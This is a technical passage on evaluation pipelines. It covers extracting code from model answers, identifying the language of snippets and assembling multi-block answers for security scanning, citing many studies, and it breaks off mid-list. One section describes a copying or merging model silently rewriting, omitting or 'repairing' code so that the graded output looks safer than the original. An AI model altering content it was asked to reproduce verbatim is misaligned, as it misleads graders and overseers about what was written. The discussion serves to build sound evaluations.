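The method has changed little. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) describes a linear model that tags text using sequences of three to five characters, built for a competition on detecting machine-written code. The team built it after noticing that some supposed code samples contained a lot of ordinary language. They trained it on code from Stack Overflow and prose from chat on Twitch, a video-streaming site.

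That training set is a poor match for model answers. Twitch chat is short and informal, whereas a model's explanation is edited prose full of function names, and a tagger is likely to mistake that prose for code. A grader would do better to spend the hour and forty minutes labelling answers from the models under test.

### Letting a language model copy the code

A language model can also do the extraction. The grader sends it the answer with an instruction to copy out only the code, exactly as written. The model can use the meaning of the text, so it would probably recognise "Input is required" as a note to the user. It can also tell a program from its sample output when both would parse as code.

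But the model generates its copy token by token, so the copy can differ from the original. The most dangerous difference for a security grader is a silent correction. If the answer hashes passwords with `hashlib.md5` and the copy has `hashlib.sha256`, the scanner finds nothing and the original model is graded as if it had avoided MD5. The copying model may also omit a line that seems unimportant, such as `app.run(debug=True)` at the end of a web application, or refuse to copy code that looks malicious. In a study of malicious requests, those refusals would remove the answers that matter most, and a pipeline that doesn't check for refusals would record them as answers without code.

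A verbatim check catches the corrections by searching the original answer for each line of the copy and rejecting the copy if any line is missing. It can ignore trailing spaces and a uniform shift of the whole block left or right, but not other indentation changes, which can alter what Python code does. It should also require the lines to appear in their original order, because a line such as `else:` or `}` will match somewhere in almost any program.

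This check can't detect omissions, since every line of a shortened copy still occurs in the answer. To find omissions, the extractor has to score the unused lines and flag any that look like code.

In a simpler design, the grader numbers the lines and asks the model only which ones are code, and an ordinary program then copies those lines. The model can still choose the wrong lines or refuse, but it can't rewrite anything.

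### How much extraction changes the score

The most detailed study of this problem, *Exploring the Impact of the Output Format* (Macedo, Tian and colleagues, 2024), is now historical. It tested eleven open models from 2023 on 3,820 code translation tasks. In one prompt, the team told the models to respond with code only. They labelled a sample of 440 answers to that prompt by hand and found that 59.3% still contained extra text. Only 26.4% were bare source code that could be passed to a compiler unchanged. The rest had explanations, complete fences, or a closing fence without an opening one.

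An older prompt without the code-only instruction produced extra text in only 32.7% of answers. The instruction probably didn't cause the difference, because the prompts also differed in other ways. The older one ended with the name of the target language, the word "Code" and a colon, which makes a model more likely to continue with code.

The team then asked for the code between triple backticks and took it out with a regular expression. The expression matched 95.45% of a hand-checked sample, but some matches contained prose, so it recovered code from 92.73%. Over all tasks, the average results were:

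| Prompt and extraction | Compiled or loaded | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Code only, whole answer compiled | 7.95% | 4.92% |
| Code only, regular expression | 35.74% | 20.98% |
| Code in backticks, regular expression | 52.19% | 31.92% |

The first two rows use the same prompt, so extraction alone multiplied the models' measured ability by four. It also changed their ranking. When the team compiled whole answers, the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama came first at 18.51%, and the largest WizardCoder model scored zero. With the backtick prompt and the regular expression, that WizardCoder model came first at 43.85%.

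By contrast, Mixtral, the largest model in the study, passed 35.60% of the tests with the code-only prompt and none with the backtick prompt. The backtick prompt ended with an opening fence for the model to continue from, but Mixtral opened a new one instead. The regular expression then captured the text between the two fences, which contained no code. The average extraction rate was above 90%, which hid Mixtral's complete failure.

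Kowalczuk and colleagues ran into the same trap with other models. They graded the same answers with four extractors, again counting translations that passed their tests:

| Extractor | Codestral | Llama 3 | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the fence lines | 23.68% | 11.25% | 13.9% |
| Also delete text that starts with a known phrase | 53.30% | 17.41% | 19.8% |
| Assume the requested fence and take the block | 53.57% | 0.00% | 13.6% |
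| Line scoring and fence repair | 56.29% | 17.91% | 21.2% |

The team reports that its extractor raised accuracy by 7.31 points, or roughly half, compared with deleting fences. A list of opening phrases accounts for 5.94 of those points, while the scoring and fence repair add only about 1.4. For Codestral, the phrase list alone more than doubled the score. Models introduce their code so predictably that a short list of phrases provides most of the benefit without a scoring scheme.

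These figures don't show how accurately the extractors label lines, since nobody labelled the lines by hand. The team also prompted the models to use fences, so the test provides little evidence about answers without them. The team generated each translation only once and reported no confidence intervals, so a difference of one or two points for a single model may be chance.

### Newer measurements

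*APILOT* (Bai, Xuan and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher extraction rates. The system steers models away from outdated library functions and wraps each request in a prompt that fixes the output format. Across seven models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, it extracted code from 98.56% to 100% of answers, and 95.53% to 99.77% of the extracted code parsed. The extraction failures came from missing backticks or from an introductory sentence where the code should have been.

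Python's parser doesn't check whether a variable exists, so undefined variable names can't have caused the parse failures, although Bai and colleagues list them among the causes. Some of the failures may have come from prose that the extractor let through.

By 2026, unwanted fences seem to be a more common problem than missing ones. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) describes a test of nine models that had to return data in a fixed structure specified only in the prompt. All 475 first attempts by Claude Haiku 4.5 began with a code fence and failed the check. After an error message, 165 of the 475 second attempts still had a fence, and no later attempt did. Such fences are a nuisance when a program expects only data, but they help a tool that extracts code.

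*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* directly compares extraction methods for Python. For the model with the bracket problem, 33.10% of samples parsed when the extractor took the last fenced block, 33.12% when any fenced block could count, and 0.04% when the parser received the whole reply. The base model reached 99.60% with either fence method. For models like these, an extractor will seldom need to fall back on line labelling, and the choice between sensible fence rules hardly matters.

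The choice of fallback still matters in the remaining cases. The pipeline in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) treats the whole reply as code if it finds no fence, so a reply in plain English fails the accuracy test as a bad program would, although a separate audit marks it as invalid. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) describes a pipeline that strips prose and fences and records whatever doesn't parse as a syntax failure, so mistakes in the stripping can be counted as the model's errors.

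*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) takes a better approach. Its extractor looks for fences first, falls back on finding function definitions by their indentation, and logs which method recovered each answer. With such a log, a security grader can check whether weaknesses or clean results cluster among the answers recovered by the fallback.

### Asking for code only

Macedo and colleagues found that telling a model to return only code is not a reliable way to avoid this work, although newer models may obey more reliably. Asking for a particular container can add problems. Some models escape line breaks twice when they put code inside JSON strings, so the program arrives as one long line. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* reports that pass rates fall almost to zero unless the extractor corrects this.

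The more serious objection is that such an instruction may change the answer under assessment, which is why Bruni and colleagues avoided it. The evidence on ordinary programming tasks is mildly reassuring. One model in the study by Macedo and colleagues, Magicoder-S-CL, used fences in about 99% of its answers whether or not the prompt asked for them. Its pass rate was nearly the same with the code-only prompt (43.12%) as with the backtick prompt (43.30%). Kowalczuk and colleagues added a worked example of the desired format to their prompt, and three models gained about one point over a prompt from the earlier study. The smallest model fell from 6.09% to 3.79%, perhaps because longer instructions confuse small models.

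With *APILOT*, a score for how well the code performed its task fell by 6.84% on average. But Bai and colleagues also gave the models a growing list of forbidden functions, so the format caused at most part of the drop, and possibly none of it.

These studies all measured whether code works, but none measured whether a format instruction changes how secure the code is or how often a model refuses, where the risk is probably greater. A model allowed to write only code has nowhere to put a plain refusal or a warning that a login check is missing. It might move the warning into a comment, drop it, or produce code for a request it would otherwise have declined. Some software can enforce a format by allowing only tokens that fit a given grammar. Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest this as future work for translation, but in a refusal study, a grammar that allows only code would make an ordinary refusal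 impossible.

For security work, it is therefore best to leave the instruction out of the main run. If a grader needs one, a milder version asks for code in a fenced block but still allows explanation. Either way, the grader can measure the instruction's effect by sending a sample of the tasks with and without it and comparing the rates of refusals, warnings and weaknesses.

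## Identifying the programming language of a snippet

After an extractor finds the code, the grader has to identify its language. That choice determines which grammar parses the code, which security rules apply and which interpreter or compiler runs it. A wrong choice can produce an empty report instead of an error, because many scanners select files by extension. A Python scanner, for example, skips a Python program saved as `answer.js`.

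Whether a snippet is vulnerable can even depend on the language version. The line `age = input("Age: ")` parses in both Python 2 and Python 3. Python 3 stores the user's input as text, but Python 2 evaluates it as Python code, so the user can make the program run their own code.

Mislabelling a snippet's language can remove vulnerable code from a security analysis. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) repeats a study by Zhang and colleagues of C and C++ snippets on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Zhang's team selected answers by the tags on the question, removed other languages with the classifier Guesslang, and scanned the rest with Cppcheck, a static analyzer for C and C++, finding weaknesses in 11,235 answers. A newer version of Guesslang labelled 4,901 of those answers as Java, so a rerun with that version would lose 44% of the vulnerable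 answers before the scan.

Jallow and Bugiel then skipped Guesslang and relied on Cppcheck to reject whatever wasn't C or C++. Cppcheck reported weaknesses in 15,724 answers, 40% more than in the original study. They suspect that Guesslang's errors explain the increase, though they had to guess which version of Cppcheck Zhang's team used.

A poor language filter can also inflate a result. In another study that Jallow and Bugiel repeated, a JavaScript checker reported violations in all 336,643 snippets. For 153,159 of them, the checker produced only parse errors, which the original team counted as violations. The team had chosen the snippets by the question's JavaScript tag, so some were probably HTML or CSS and others incomplete JavaScript.

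### Evidence in the answer

Linguist, the program that labels files by language in GitHub repositories, applies its tests in a fixed order. GitHub gives the order as editor settings inside the file, well-known file names, the interpreter directive on the first line, the file extension, an XML header, hand-written rules and, last, a statistical classifier. Each test either identifies the language or narrows the list of candidates.

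A snippet in a model's answer seldom has a file name of its own, but it often has an info string. A reasonable order for such snippets, strongest evidence first, is:

| Evidence | Example | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Info string | `python` after the opening fence | A model may label TypeScript as `js`, or put program output in a `bash` block |
| File name in the prose | "Save this as `app.py`" | The sentence may name a file that the program reads |
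| Interpreter directive | `#!/usr/bin/env python3` | Only scripts have one, and `python` without a number leaves the version open |
| Imports | `#include <iostream>` means C++ | `#include <stdio.h>` fits both C and C++, and fragments often lack imports |
| Trial parsing | Only one candidate's parser accepts the code | Short code may parse in several languages, and incomplete code in none |
| Statistical classifier | "82% Ruby" | It may name a language for any text, even prose |

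When a snippet had no valid language tag, Khanmohammadi and colleagues labelled it with a classifier that covers 26 languages and has a reported accuracy of 95%. They concluded that up to 5% of those labels may be wrong. The true share could be higher if the classifier's developers tested it on longer or cleaner code than the code found in chats.

File extensions are good evidence but not conclusive. GitHub's *C# or Java?* (2019) notes that C, C++ and Objective-C share an extension. It reports that Linguist is 84% accurate on files, but that accuracy drops considerably when the extension is missing, as it is for most snippets.

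Trial parsing, which can also locate unfenced code, is better at confirming a language than at ruling one out. Zhang's team started with 527,932 answers tagged C or C++ that had snippets of at least five lines. Guesslang kept 490,778 of them, but in the repeat study Cppcheck accepted only 141,215. Much of what Cppcheck rejected was probably real C or C++ that didn't form a complete program, so a failed parse should count against a candidate language but not eliminate it.

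### How a classifier reads short text

The simplest classifiers count tokens. During training, a naive Bayes classifier records how often each token occurs in each language. Given a snippet with tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, it computes a score for every language L:

P(L | snippet) ∝ P(L) × P(t₁ | L) × P(t₂ | L) × …

P(L) is the prior, the probability of the language before the classifier reads any code. The other factors are the frequencies of the tokens in that language. The classifier divides each score by the sum of all the scores so they add up to 1. The classifier is "naive" because it treats the tokens as independent.

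If `elif` makes up one token in 200 in Python and one in 100,000 in Ruby, a single `elif` favors Python by 500 to 1. A name such as `total`, which is about equally common in both, barely changes the odds. A long file usually contains several tokens like `elif`, but a three-line snippet may have none. A token that never occurred in a language's training data would make that language's product of token probabilities zero, so the classifier adds a small constant to every count.

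*FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* describes a classifier of this type that the team uses to choose a parser. It uses sequences of three to eight characters instead of whole tokens, so it also picks up punctuation such as `);`. The team trained it on Rosetta Code, a site that collects solutions to the same tasks in many languages.

Alreshedy, Dharmaretnam and colleagues also started from token frequencies in *Predicting the Programming Language of Questions and Snippets of StackOverflow* (2018), but passed them to a series of decision trees, each correcting errors made by the trees before it.

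Neural classifiers learn their own features. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (2024), in *Magika*, describe Google's tool for identifying file types:

1. It reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file, and pads the input if the file is too short.
2. A small neural network processes the bytes in groups of four and gives a probability for each of 113 file types.
3. The tool returns the most probable type that reaches its own confidence threshold. The team set each threshold so that 99% of the files given that label would really be of that type.
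4. If no type reaches its threshold, the tool returns a generic label, "text" or "unknown".

The generic label helps a security grader by marking the snippets that need more evidence. Fratantonio and colleagues report that Guesslang has no such label and assigns a language even to random text. The classifier from Alreshedy and colleagues also had to choose a language for every snippet. It often labelled the hardest ones Objective-C, and only 42% of the snippets with that label were in Objective-C.

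### Accuracy on snippets and whole files

The most useful recent test is by Jallow and Bugiel, who drew 385 random snippets from the 20 million on Stack Overflow. Two researchers manually checked the labels from GPT-4o and Guesslang and the tags on the questions. GPT-4o was right for 93% of the snippets, the tags for 64% and Guesslang for 55%. All three were wrong for 21 snippets. The researchers could see the labels before judging them, which may have made them more lenient.

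Guesslang did better on common languages. When it assigned a snippet to Python, JavaScript, Java or C/C++, it was right 89% of the time. But it found only 69% of the snippets in those languages, while GPT-4o found 99%.

*Geographic Variation in Stack Overflow Code Quality* (2026) reports a much higher accuracy for Guesslang, 84.67%, from its team's own check. Guesslang returned no language for 4,551 of that team's snippets, which is inconsistent with it always giving an answer, so the studies may have used different versions or settings.

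An older tool, described in *SCC* (2018), used naive Bayes to identify the language of Stack Overflow snippets with 75% accuracy, compared with 55.5% for a commercial classifier. The table also includes results from tests on whole files. F1 is a combined score that is high only if a tool finds most files of a type and rarely gives that label to other files.

| Method | Source of the result | Tested on | Result |
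|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Jallow and Bugiel | Snippets | 93% accuracy |
| Guesslang | Jallow and Bugiel | Snippets | 55% accuracy |
| Guesslang | *Geographic Variation in Stack Overflow Code Quality* | Snippets | 84.67% accuracy |
| Decision trees | Alreshedy and colleagues | Snippets | 77.7% accuracy |
| Naive Bayes | *SCC* | Snippets | 75% accuracy |
| Linguist | GitHub | Whole files | 84% accuracy |
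| Guesslang | Fratantonio and colleagues | Whole files | 77% average F1 on the text types it supports |
| Magika | Fratantonio and colleagues | Whole files | 99% average F1 on text types |

Magika's score is for complete files, so it doesn't show that Magika would beat GPT-4o on snippets. Accuracy also depends on length. Alreshedy and colleagues found that it improved as they raised the minimum snippet size from 10 to 100 characters. Magika's accuracy stayed above 99% for most file sizes and fell slightly below about 100 bytes, where it more often returned a generic label. But a very short complete file is probably easier to identify than 100 bytes from the middle of a function.

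For an evaluation with a few thousand answers, a language model is probably the best classifier available. Jallow and Bugiel consider GPT-4o too expensive to scale, but they were working with millions of snippets.

### Closely related languages

High scores can hide confusion between related languages because some tests merge them. Magika counts TypeScript as JavaScript, and its 113 types include C but not C++. Fratantonio and colleagues say both gaps came up when they offered the tool to the developers of the VS Code editor. Alreshedy and colleagues put every version of Python under one label. *SCC* lists the ten most telling tokens for C, C++ and C#, which show why a token counter confuses the three.

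A grader doesn't always need to tell similar languages apart. TypeScript's grammar accepts nearly all JavaScript, so one parser can handle both. But C++ compilers reject some valid C. For example, `int *p = malloc(40);` needs an explicit type conversion in C++. If nothing in a snippet shows whether it is C or C++, the grader should try both.

A Python snippet containing a line such as `print "done"` is written in Python 2, since Python 3 rejects that syntax. Without such a line, code from a current model is probably Python 3, unless the request mentions version 2 or old code.

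### Snippets that resist a single label

The line `print("hello")` runs in Python, Lua, Ruby, Perl, R and Swift. It is also valid JavaScript, although in a browser it opens the print dialog. No classifier can identify the language from this line alone, but that doesn't matter for security grading, because a scanner would find nothing wrong in any of these languages.

SQL inside a Python string is a different problem:

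```python
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

This snippet is Python, although most of its words are SQL and a token counter may label it SQL. The label matters because the weakness is in the Python code that adds outside input to the SQL command. If a grader extracts the SQL and scans it separately, the scan will miss the weakness.

When HTML contains JavaScript, the grader needs to separate the two. The HTML parser finds the `script` elements, and their contents go to a JavaScript analyzer. JavaScript can also occur in attributes such as `onclick`, which a search for `script` elements misses. The grader should keep the original line numbers so that each finding points to the right place in the answer. Magika would return only one label for the page, and Fratantonio and colleagues leave files with several languages to future work.

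A shell script can also write a program in another language:

```bash
cat > count.py << 'EOF'
import sys
print(len(sys.stdin.read().split()))
EOF
python3 count.py < notes.txt
```

A shell parser treats the two Python lines as plain text, so a shell scanner doesn't check them. The grader should scan the script as shell, then save the lines between the two `EOF` markers as `count.py` and scan that file as Python. Without the quotation marks around the first `EOF`, the shell would replace anything that looks like a shell variable before writing the file, so the Python that runs might differ from the Python in the answer.

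Sometimes the language is clear but the analyzer doesn't support the version or dialect. For example, a scanner built for Python 3 can't parse `print "done"`, so the correct record is "Python 2, unanalyzable". Trying other languages until a parser accepts the code would produce a clean report on a different program from the one the model wrote.

### Choosing a language or keeping several

These steps keep a weak guess from deciding the result:

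1. List every language suggested by the info string, file names, directive, imports or request, and add the classifier's top two or three.
2. Parse the snippet with each candidate's grammar, and lower the rank of those that fail.
3. Estimate each candidate's probability. If one is above 95%, use it alone.
4. Otherwise, run the appropriate analyzer for every candidate above 5%.
5. If the results agree, report that result. If they differ, record the candidates, their probabilities and what each analyzer found.

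The two thresholds are only starting points, and a grader should check them on a hand-labelled sample. The request enters the estimate as the prior. Take this snippet, which is valid in C, C++, Java and C# inside a suitable function:

```text
int total = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) total += values[i];
```

All the figures in this example are invented. A classifier with no information about the request gives Java a probability of 40%. The user asked for C, and this model answers such requests in C 90% of the time. Multiplying the two columns and dividing each product by their sum, 0.208, gives the last column.

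| Language | Classifier alone | Prior from the request | Product | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20% | 90% | 0.180 | 86.5% |
| C++ | 30% | 6% | 0.018 | 8.7% |
| Java | 40% | 2% | 0.008 | 3.8% |
| C# | 10% | 2% | 0.002 | 1.0% |

With the classifier alone, the grader would scan the snippet as Java. With the prior, C is clearly the most probable language but stays below 95%, so the grader scans the snippet as both C and C++. Java would be more probable than C only if the classifier favored Java by more than 45 to 1. Zhang's team had similar evidence in the C and C++ tags, but when the classifier and the tags disagreed, their pipeline used the classifier's result without weighing the two.

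The calculation assumes that the classifier was trained on about the same number of examples per language and hasn't already used the request. If either assumption is false, the grader would count some of the evidence twice.

Real data also support using the surrounding text. Alreshedy and colleagues identified the language of 77.7% of questions from the code alone, 81.1% from the title and prose alone, and 91.1% from both. But they had removed questions with more than one language tag, so the gain may be smaller on messier data.

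The prior probability that a snippet is in the requested language should never be 100%, because then no evidence in the code could change the result. Moumoula, Kabore and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Programming Language Confusion* that code models sometimes answer in a different language from the one requested, often Python or a language with similar syntax. A grader can estimate the prior by counting how often the model used the requested language in answers whose language is obvious.

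The final score should reflect the remaining uncertainty about each snippet's language. If 200 of 1,000 answers have a weakness under every candidate language and another 30 have one under only some, the grader should report the weakness rate as a range of 20% to 23%.

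## Deciding how the pieces of an answer fit together

An answer with a single code block needs no assembly. If there are several blocks, the grader has to work out how they relate, because the second might extend the first, correct it or show its output. This decision can change the security result. For example, if the second block removes a weakness in the first, the analyzer runs on the safe version only if the grader applies the correction.

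### Relations between blocks

A later block can relate to an earlier one in seven ways:

| Relation | What the later block is | Cue in the prose | Cue in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | More of the same file | "Next, add" | Uses earlier names and redefines none |
| Replacement | A full substitute for earlier code, even if only one line | "Replace this with" | Repeats a definition or line with small changes |
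| Alternative | Another option, from which the user picks one | "Or, if you use PostgreSQL" | Repeats a definition, often with a different library |
| Separate file | Another file of the project | "In `config.py`" | A file name in the first comment, another language, or an import of the other file |
| Usage example | A demonstration of earlier code | "You can call it like this" | Calls with literal values, no new definitions |
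| Expected output | What the program prints | "This prints" | Values or log lines, often without a language name |
| Edit | Changes to earlier code, with the unchanged parts left out | "Change the loop as follows" | Lines that start with `+` or `-`, or a comment such as `# rest unchanged` |

Replacements and alternatives are the hardest to tell apart, since in both cases the answer defines the same function twice. Often the only difference is in the prose, which might say "use this instead" for a replacement or "you could also use this" for an alternative. If the grader puts both versions in one Python file, the later definition overrides the earlier one when the program runs, but a pattern scanner checks both and may report a weakness in the one that never runs. A Go file containing both definitions wouldn't compile.

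A usage example can look like a continuation of the program because both call functions defined earlier. If the grader keeps the example `connect("admin", "test123")` in the program, a scanner may report a hard-coded password, although the line only shows how to call the function.

Cues can also conflict. A model may introduce a block with "add this below" even though the block redefines a function from the previous one. Following the instruction would leave the user with two versions of the function, and it isn't clear whether this is intended.

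### Literate programming

Literate programming, which Donald Knuth introduced in 1984, also mixes code with explanation, but the author states how the pieces fit. Every piece has a name, and writing that name inside another piece inserts the code there. In noweb, a later tool of this kind, a small program might look like this:

```text
The program counts the words in its input.

<<count.py>>=
<<imports>>
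print(len(sys.stdin.read().split()))
@
It needs one module.

<<imports>>=
import sys
```

The line with `@` ends the code and returns to prose. A program traditionally called tangle follows the names and writes the source file. It puts `import sys` first, although that line comes last in the document. If two pieces have the same name, noweb joins them in the order they appear. Tangling involves no guesswork, so two people who run it on the same document get the same program.

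Models rarely name their code blocks, though they usually come closest by putting a file name above the code. A grader could ask for names in the prompt, but changing the prompt might also change the answer.

### An assembly algorithm

Without names, the grader has to infer the structure from the cues:

1. Label each block. Use the sentence before it, its info string, and the names it defines and uses. Record the relation, the earlier block it refers to and, if the cues conflict, a second choice.
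2. Assign each block to a file. If the answer states a file name, use it. Otherwise, put the block with the code whose names it uses, provided the languages match.
3. Set aside expected output and usage examples. An example may be useful later for starting the program in a sandbox.
4. Apply replacements and edits in the order of the answer, so that a second correction changes the result of the first.
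5. Link uses to definitions. For every name a file uses, look for a definition or import in the same file, then in the other files, then in the prose. If the prose names an import, add it. Leave any other missing name unresolved, since it may need a stub.
6. Order the pieces within each file. Code that runs as soon as the file loads has to come after the definitions it needs. In Python, a function body can refer to functions further down. Where several orders would work, keep the order of the answer.
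7. Parse each file. If one fails, try the second-choice labels, but don't change the code. If no labelling parses, the syntax error is probably the model's own.
8. If the cues support two or more assemblies about equally well, keep them all and analyze each one.

Five uncertain blocks with two possible labels each give 32 assemblies, which a scanner can still process quickly. The grader should also record the block and line of the answer that each program line came from, so that every finding can be traced to the model's text.

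*ZS4C* (2024) describes CSnippEx, a plug-in by Terragni and colleagues designed to assemble Java snippets from Stack Overflow into files that compile. One component sorts the snippets into files, another finds the libraries they need, and a third completes the code. The plug-in produced compilable files for 40,410 of 242,175 posts, or about 17%.

Compiling is a sensible goal for a programmer who wants working code, but it doesn't help a grader decide whether a new version replaces the old one or is an alternative to it, because both may compile.

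### Applying diffs and elisions

Models commonly write an edit as either a unified diff or an elided edit. A unified diff groups the changes into hunks. Each hunk has a header with line numbers and line counts, followed by removed lines marked with a minus sign, added lines marked with a plus sign and a few unchanged lines for context. An elided edit looks like ordinary code but has placeholders in place of unchanged lines.

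Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *AiXapply*, divide the work of applying an elided edit into three steps:

1. Match: find the place in the file, using unchanged lines in the edit as anchors.
2. Merge: put the new code there.
3. Expand: replace each placeholder with the exact lines it stands for.

The anchors have to match exactly one place in the file. If they match none or several, the procedure should stop instead of guessing. Longer anchors make multiple matches less likely but don't rule them out, since even a complete block of code can occur more than once in a file, as *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) points out.

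Deletions are riskier for a security grader. Under the rules that Jiang and colleagues use, an edit can delete code simply by leaving it out without a placeholder. Suppose an answer first gives this function:

```python
def delete_note(note_id):
    check_login()
    notes.pop(note_id)
    save(notes)
```

It then says "to avoid an error when the note doesn't exist, change it like this":

```python
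def delete_note(note_id):
    notes.pop(note_id, None)
    # ... rest unchanged ...
```

The placeholder stands for `save(notes)`, but no placeholder stands for `check_login()`. Under the strict rule, the edit deletes the login check, and the grader would record a serious weakness. But the model may simply have left out a second placeholder. Since the prose doesn't mention removing the check, the grader should keep both versions.

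Jiang and colleagues also measured how well models apply edits. They took real changes from public code repositories, had a model rewrite them as elided edits, and kept 1,637 for testing, in 20 languages and file types. Three large models then had to produce the result in different formats. The table gives the share of correct files:

| Model | Unified diff | Search and replace | Whole file |
|---|---|---|---|
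| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.0% | 74.9% | 91.6% |
| GLM-5 | 64.9% | 90.5% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.4% | 86.6% | 94.8% |

Some diffs failed because they had malformed headers or wrong line numbers. A grader can avoid many of these failures by ignoring the line numbers and searching for the diff's context and removed lines.

The whole-file results probably overstate the models' accuracy a little. The team dropped edits that the same three models failed in at least five of six attempts, because most of those it inspected had faulty data. The models also had the complete file, while a mixed answer often contains only a function or two. When the team supplied only part of a file, DeepSeek's accuracy was 85.0%.

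A different comparison, in *No One-Size-Fits-All* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict the table. Claude Opus 4.1 attempted 500 real repair tasks, each limited to one file. It solved 48.2% with search and replace, 22.4% with placeholder drafts that a smaller model completed, and 12.6% by rewriting the code in full.

But their model had to work out the repair as well as write it down, and each format came with a different editing system. The search-and-replace system could also search the code and retry. Their results therefore mostly reflect how well the model solved problems. Jiang and colleagues' study is closer to a grader's situation, where the edit already exists and only has to go into the right place.

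Even so, a grader should be careful about letting a model produce the merged file. More than half of DeepSeek's errors were changes outside the requested edit. These changes affected about 4.5% of all test files. If a model repairs an unrelated weakness during the merge, the original answer would look safer than it was. The scoring also ignored whitespace in code, so some Python files with wrong indentation may have counted as correct.

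As with extraction, it is safer to let the model choose only where the edit goes and have an ordinary program copy the lines. If the model writes the merged file itself, the grader can run a similar verbatim check against the earlier code and the edit together, and list any lines that disappeared.

### Edits across turns

In a conversation, an edit may refer to code from several answers earlier, so the grader has to carry the assembled program from turn to turn. It also has to search the user's messages, because a placeholder often stands for code the user pasted in.

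*Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,376 coding tasks with three turns each. It tests only the final program for correctness and security, so a weakness that the model introduces in the first turn and removes in the third doesn't count.

For tasks that add features step by step, they join the code from all three answers. This is reasonable when the last answer contains only the newest function. It also works in Python when a later answer repeats an earlier function, because the later definition takes effect, but the Go compiler rejects the duplicate.

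Claude Opus 4 wrote correct and secure code for 51.9% of the single-turn versions, 30.8% of the step-by-step versions, and 41.7% of the tasks that revised earlier code. The benchmark includes both languages, so the joining rule may account for part of the drop on the step-by-step tasks.

In another test, six models wrote a full program in the first turn and only diffs after that. Rawal and colleagues applied each diff to rebuild the program. For all six models, the share of correct and secure programs was lower than when they wrote the full program every time. It dropped from 48.1% to 37.7% for o4-mini and from 42.9% to 22.6% for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, but by only about two percentage points for o3.

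Diffs that didn't apply properly could explain some of this. But working but insecure programs also became more common for every model, rising from 14.5% to 19.2% for o4-mini. A failed diff would seldom leave a program that passes the tests for the new feature, so some of the weaknesses probably came from the edits themselves.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks how to look up customers by name in a small web application, and the model replies:

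~~~~text
This function finds a user by name. It needs Python's sqlite3 module.

```python
def find_user(name):
    db = sqlite3.connect("shop.db")
    rows = db.execute("SELECT id, name FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
    return rows.fetchone()
```

Names with an apostrophe will break the query. Replace this line with:

```python
rows = db.execute("SELECT id, name FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
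```

Then call the function from your route:

```python
from flask import Flask, request

app = Flask(__name__)

@app.route("/user")
def show_user():
    name = request.args["name"]
    # ... your existing checks ...
    return str(find_user(name))
```

A visit to /user?name=Ada shows:

```
(1, 'Ada')
```
~~~~

The original query is open to SQL injection. The corrected line passes the name separately, so the database treats it only as data.

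The algorithm labels the corrected line as a replacement because of the words "replace this line with". "This line" is vague, but only one earlier line assigns `rows` and calls `db.execute`, as the new line does. The grader replaces that line with the new one, keeping the original indentation.

The route is a continuation, since it calls `find_user` and redefines nothing. The last block is expected output, so the grader sets it aside. The name `sqlite3` has no definition in any block, but the prose says that it is a module, so the grader adds the import. The result is:

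```python
import sqlite3

def find_user(name):
    db = sqlite3.connect("shop.db")
    rows = db.execute("SELECT id, name FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
    return rows.fetchone()

from flask import Flask, request

app = Flask(__name__)

@app.route("/user")
def show_user():
    name = request.args["name"]
    # ... your existing checks ...
    return str(find_user(name))
```

The second import is in an unusual place, but moving it would change the model's code for no benefit. The file parses, and an analyzer should find no injection.

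That result depends on how the grader labels the corrected line:

| Relation chosen | What happens to the original query | Injection finding |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | It disappears | No |
| Alternative | It stays in one of two programs | In one program only |
| Continuation | It stays, and the corrected line goes below the function | Yes |

The continuation would also crash in a sandbox because the corrected line would run when the file loads, and no `db` variable exists outside the function.

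Because the prose contains "replace this line with", the first row is clearly right. If the model had written "you can also write the query like this" instead, the code would be the same, but the grader would have to keep both programs and report that the finding appears in one of them.

A data-flow analyzer also needs the import. Without it, the analyzer can't identify `db.execute` as a call that sends a command to a database, so it would report nothing even for the original query. A pattern scanner that searches for SQL text joined to a variable would still flag the query.

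The grader can't fill in the route's placeholder from the answer, because it refers to code in the user's own project. The placeholder is a comment, so it doesn't interfere with parsing. But if the existing checks reject everything except letters, nobody could exploit the original query through this route. An analyzer would still report the injection, so in any assembly that keeps the original query, the grader should note in the finding that the checks are missing.

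### What existing pipelines do

Published evaluations mostly use simpler rules. These are the results they would give for the database answer:

| Rule | What the analyzer receives | Pattern scanner | Data-flow analyzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | The original function | Injection | Nothing |
| Last block | `(1, 'Ada')` | Nothing | Nothing |
| Each block separately | Four small files | Injection | Nothing |
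| All blocks joined | The original function, the loose corrected line, the route and the output | Injection | Nothing |
| Assembly by relation | The corrected program | Nothing | Nothing |

The last-block rule gives the same result as the full assembly only by luck. The sample output is a valid Python tuple, so the scanner reports a clean file without checking any of the program. When all the blocks are joined, the data-flow analyzer fails to detect the injection only because the import is missing. A grader who added the import would get an injection finding for a line that the answer tells the user to replace.

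Rydén and colleagues use the first code block in an answer. They prompt the model to put all the code in one block, which should make answers with several blocks less common. Using only the first block discards everything the answer adds later and penalizes a model that corrects itself. When a program fails its tests, their framework can return the error to the model for another attempt. Their example is a missing `math` import, so this step could restore an import that the first block lacked, though in a new answer.

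Bruni and colleagues leave the assembly to the model. Their procedure for each answer is:

1. Search for fenced blocks with a regular expression. If there is one, take its contents. If there are none, treat the whole answer as code.
2. Parse the code and check the height of its syntax tree.
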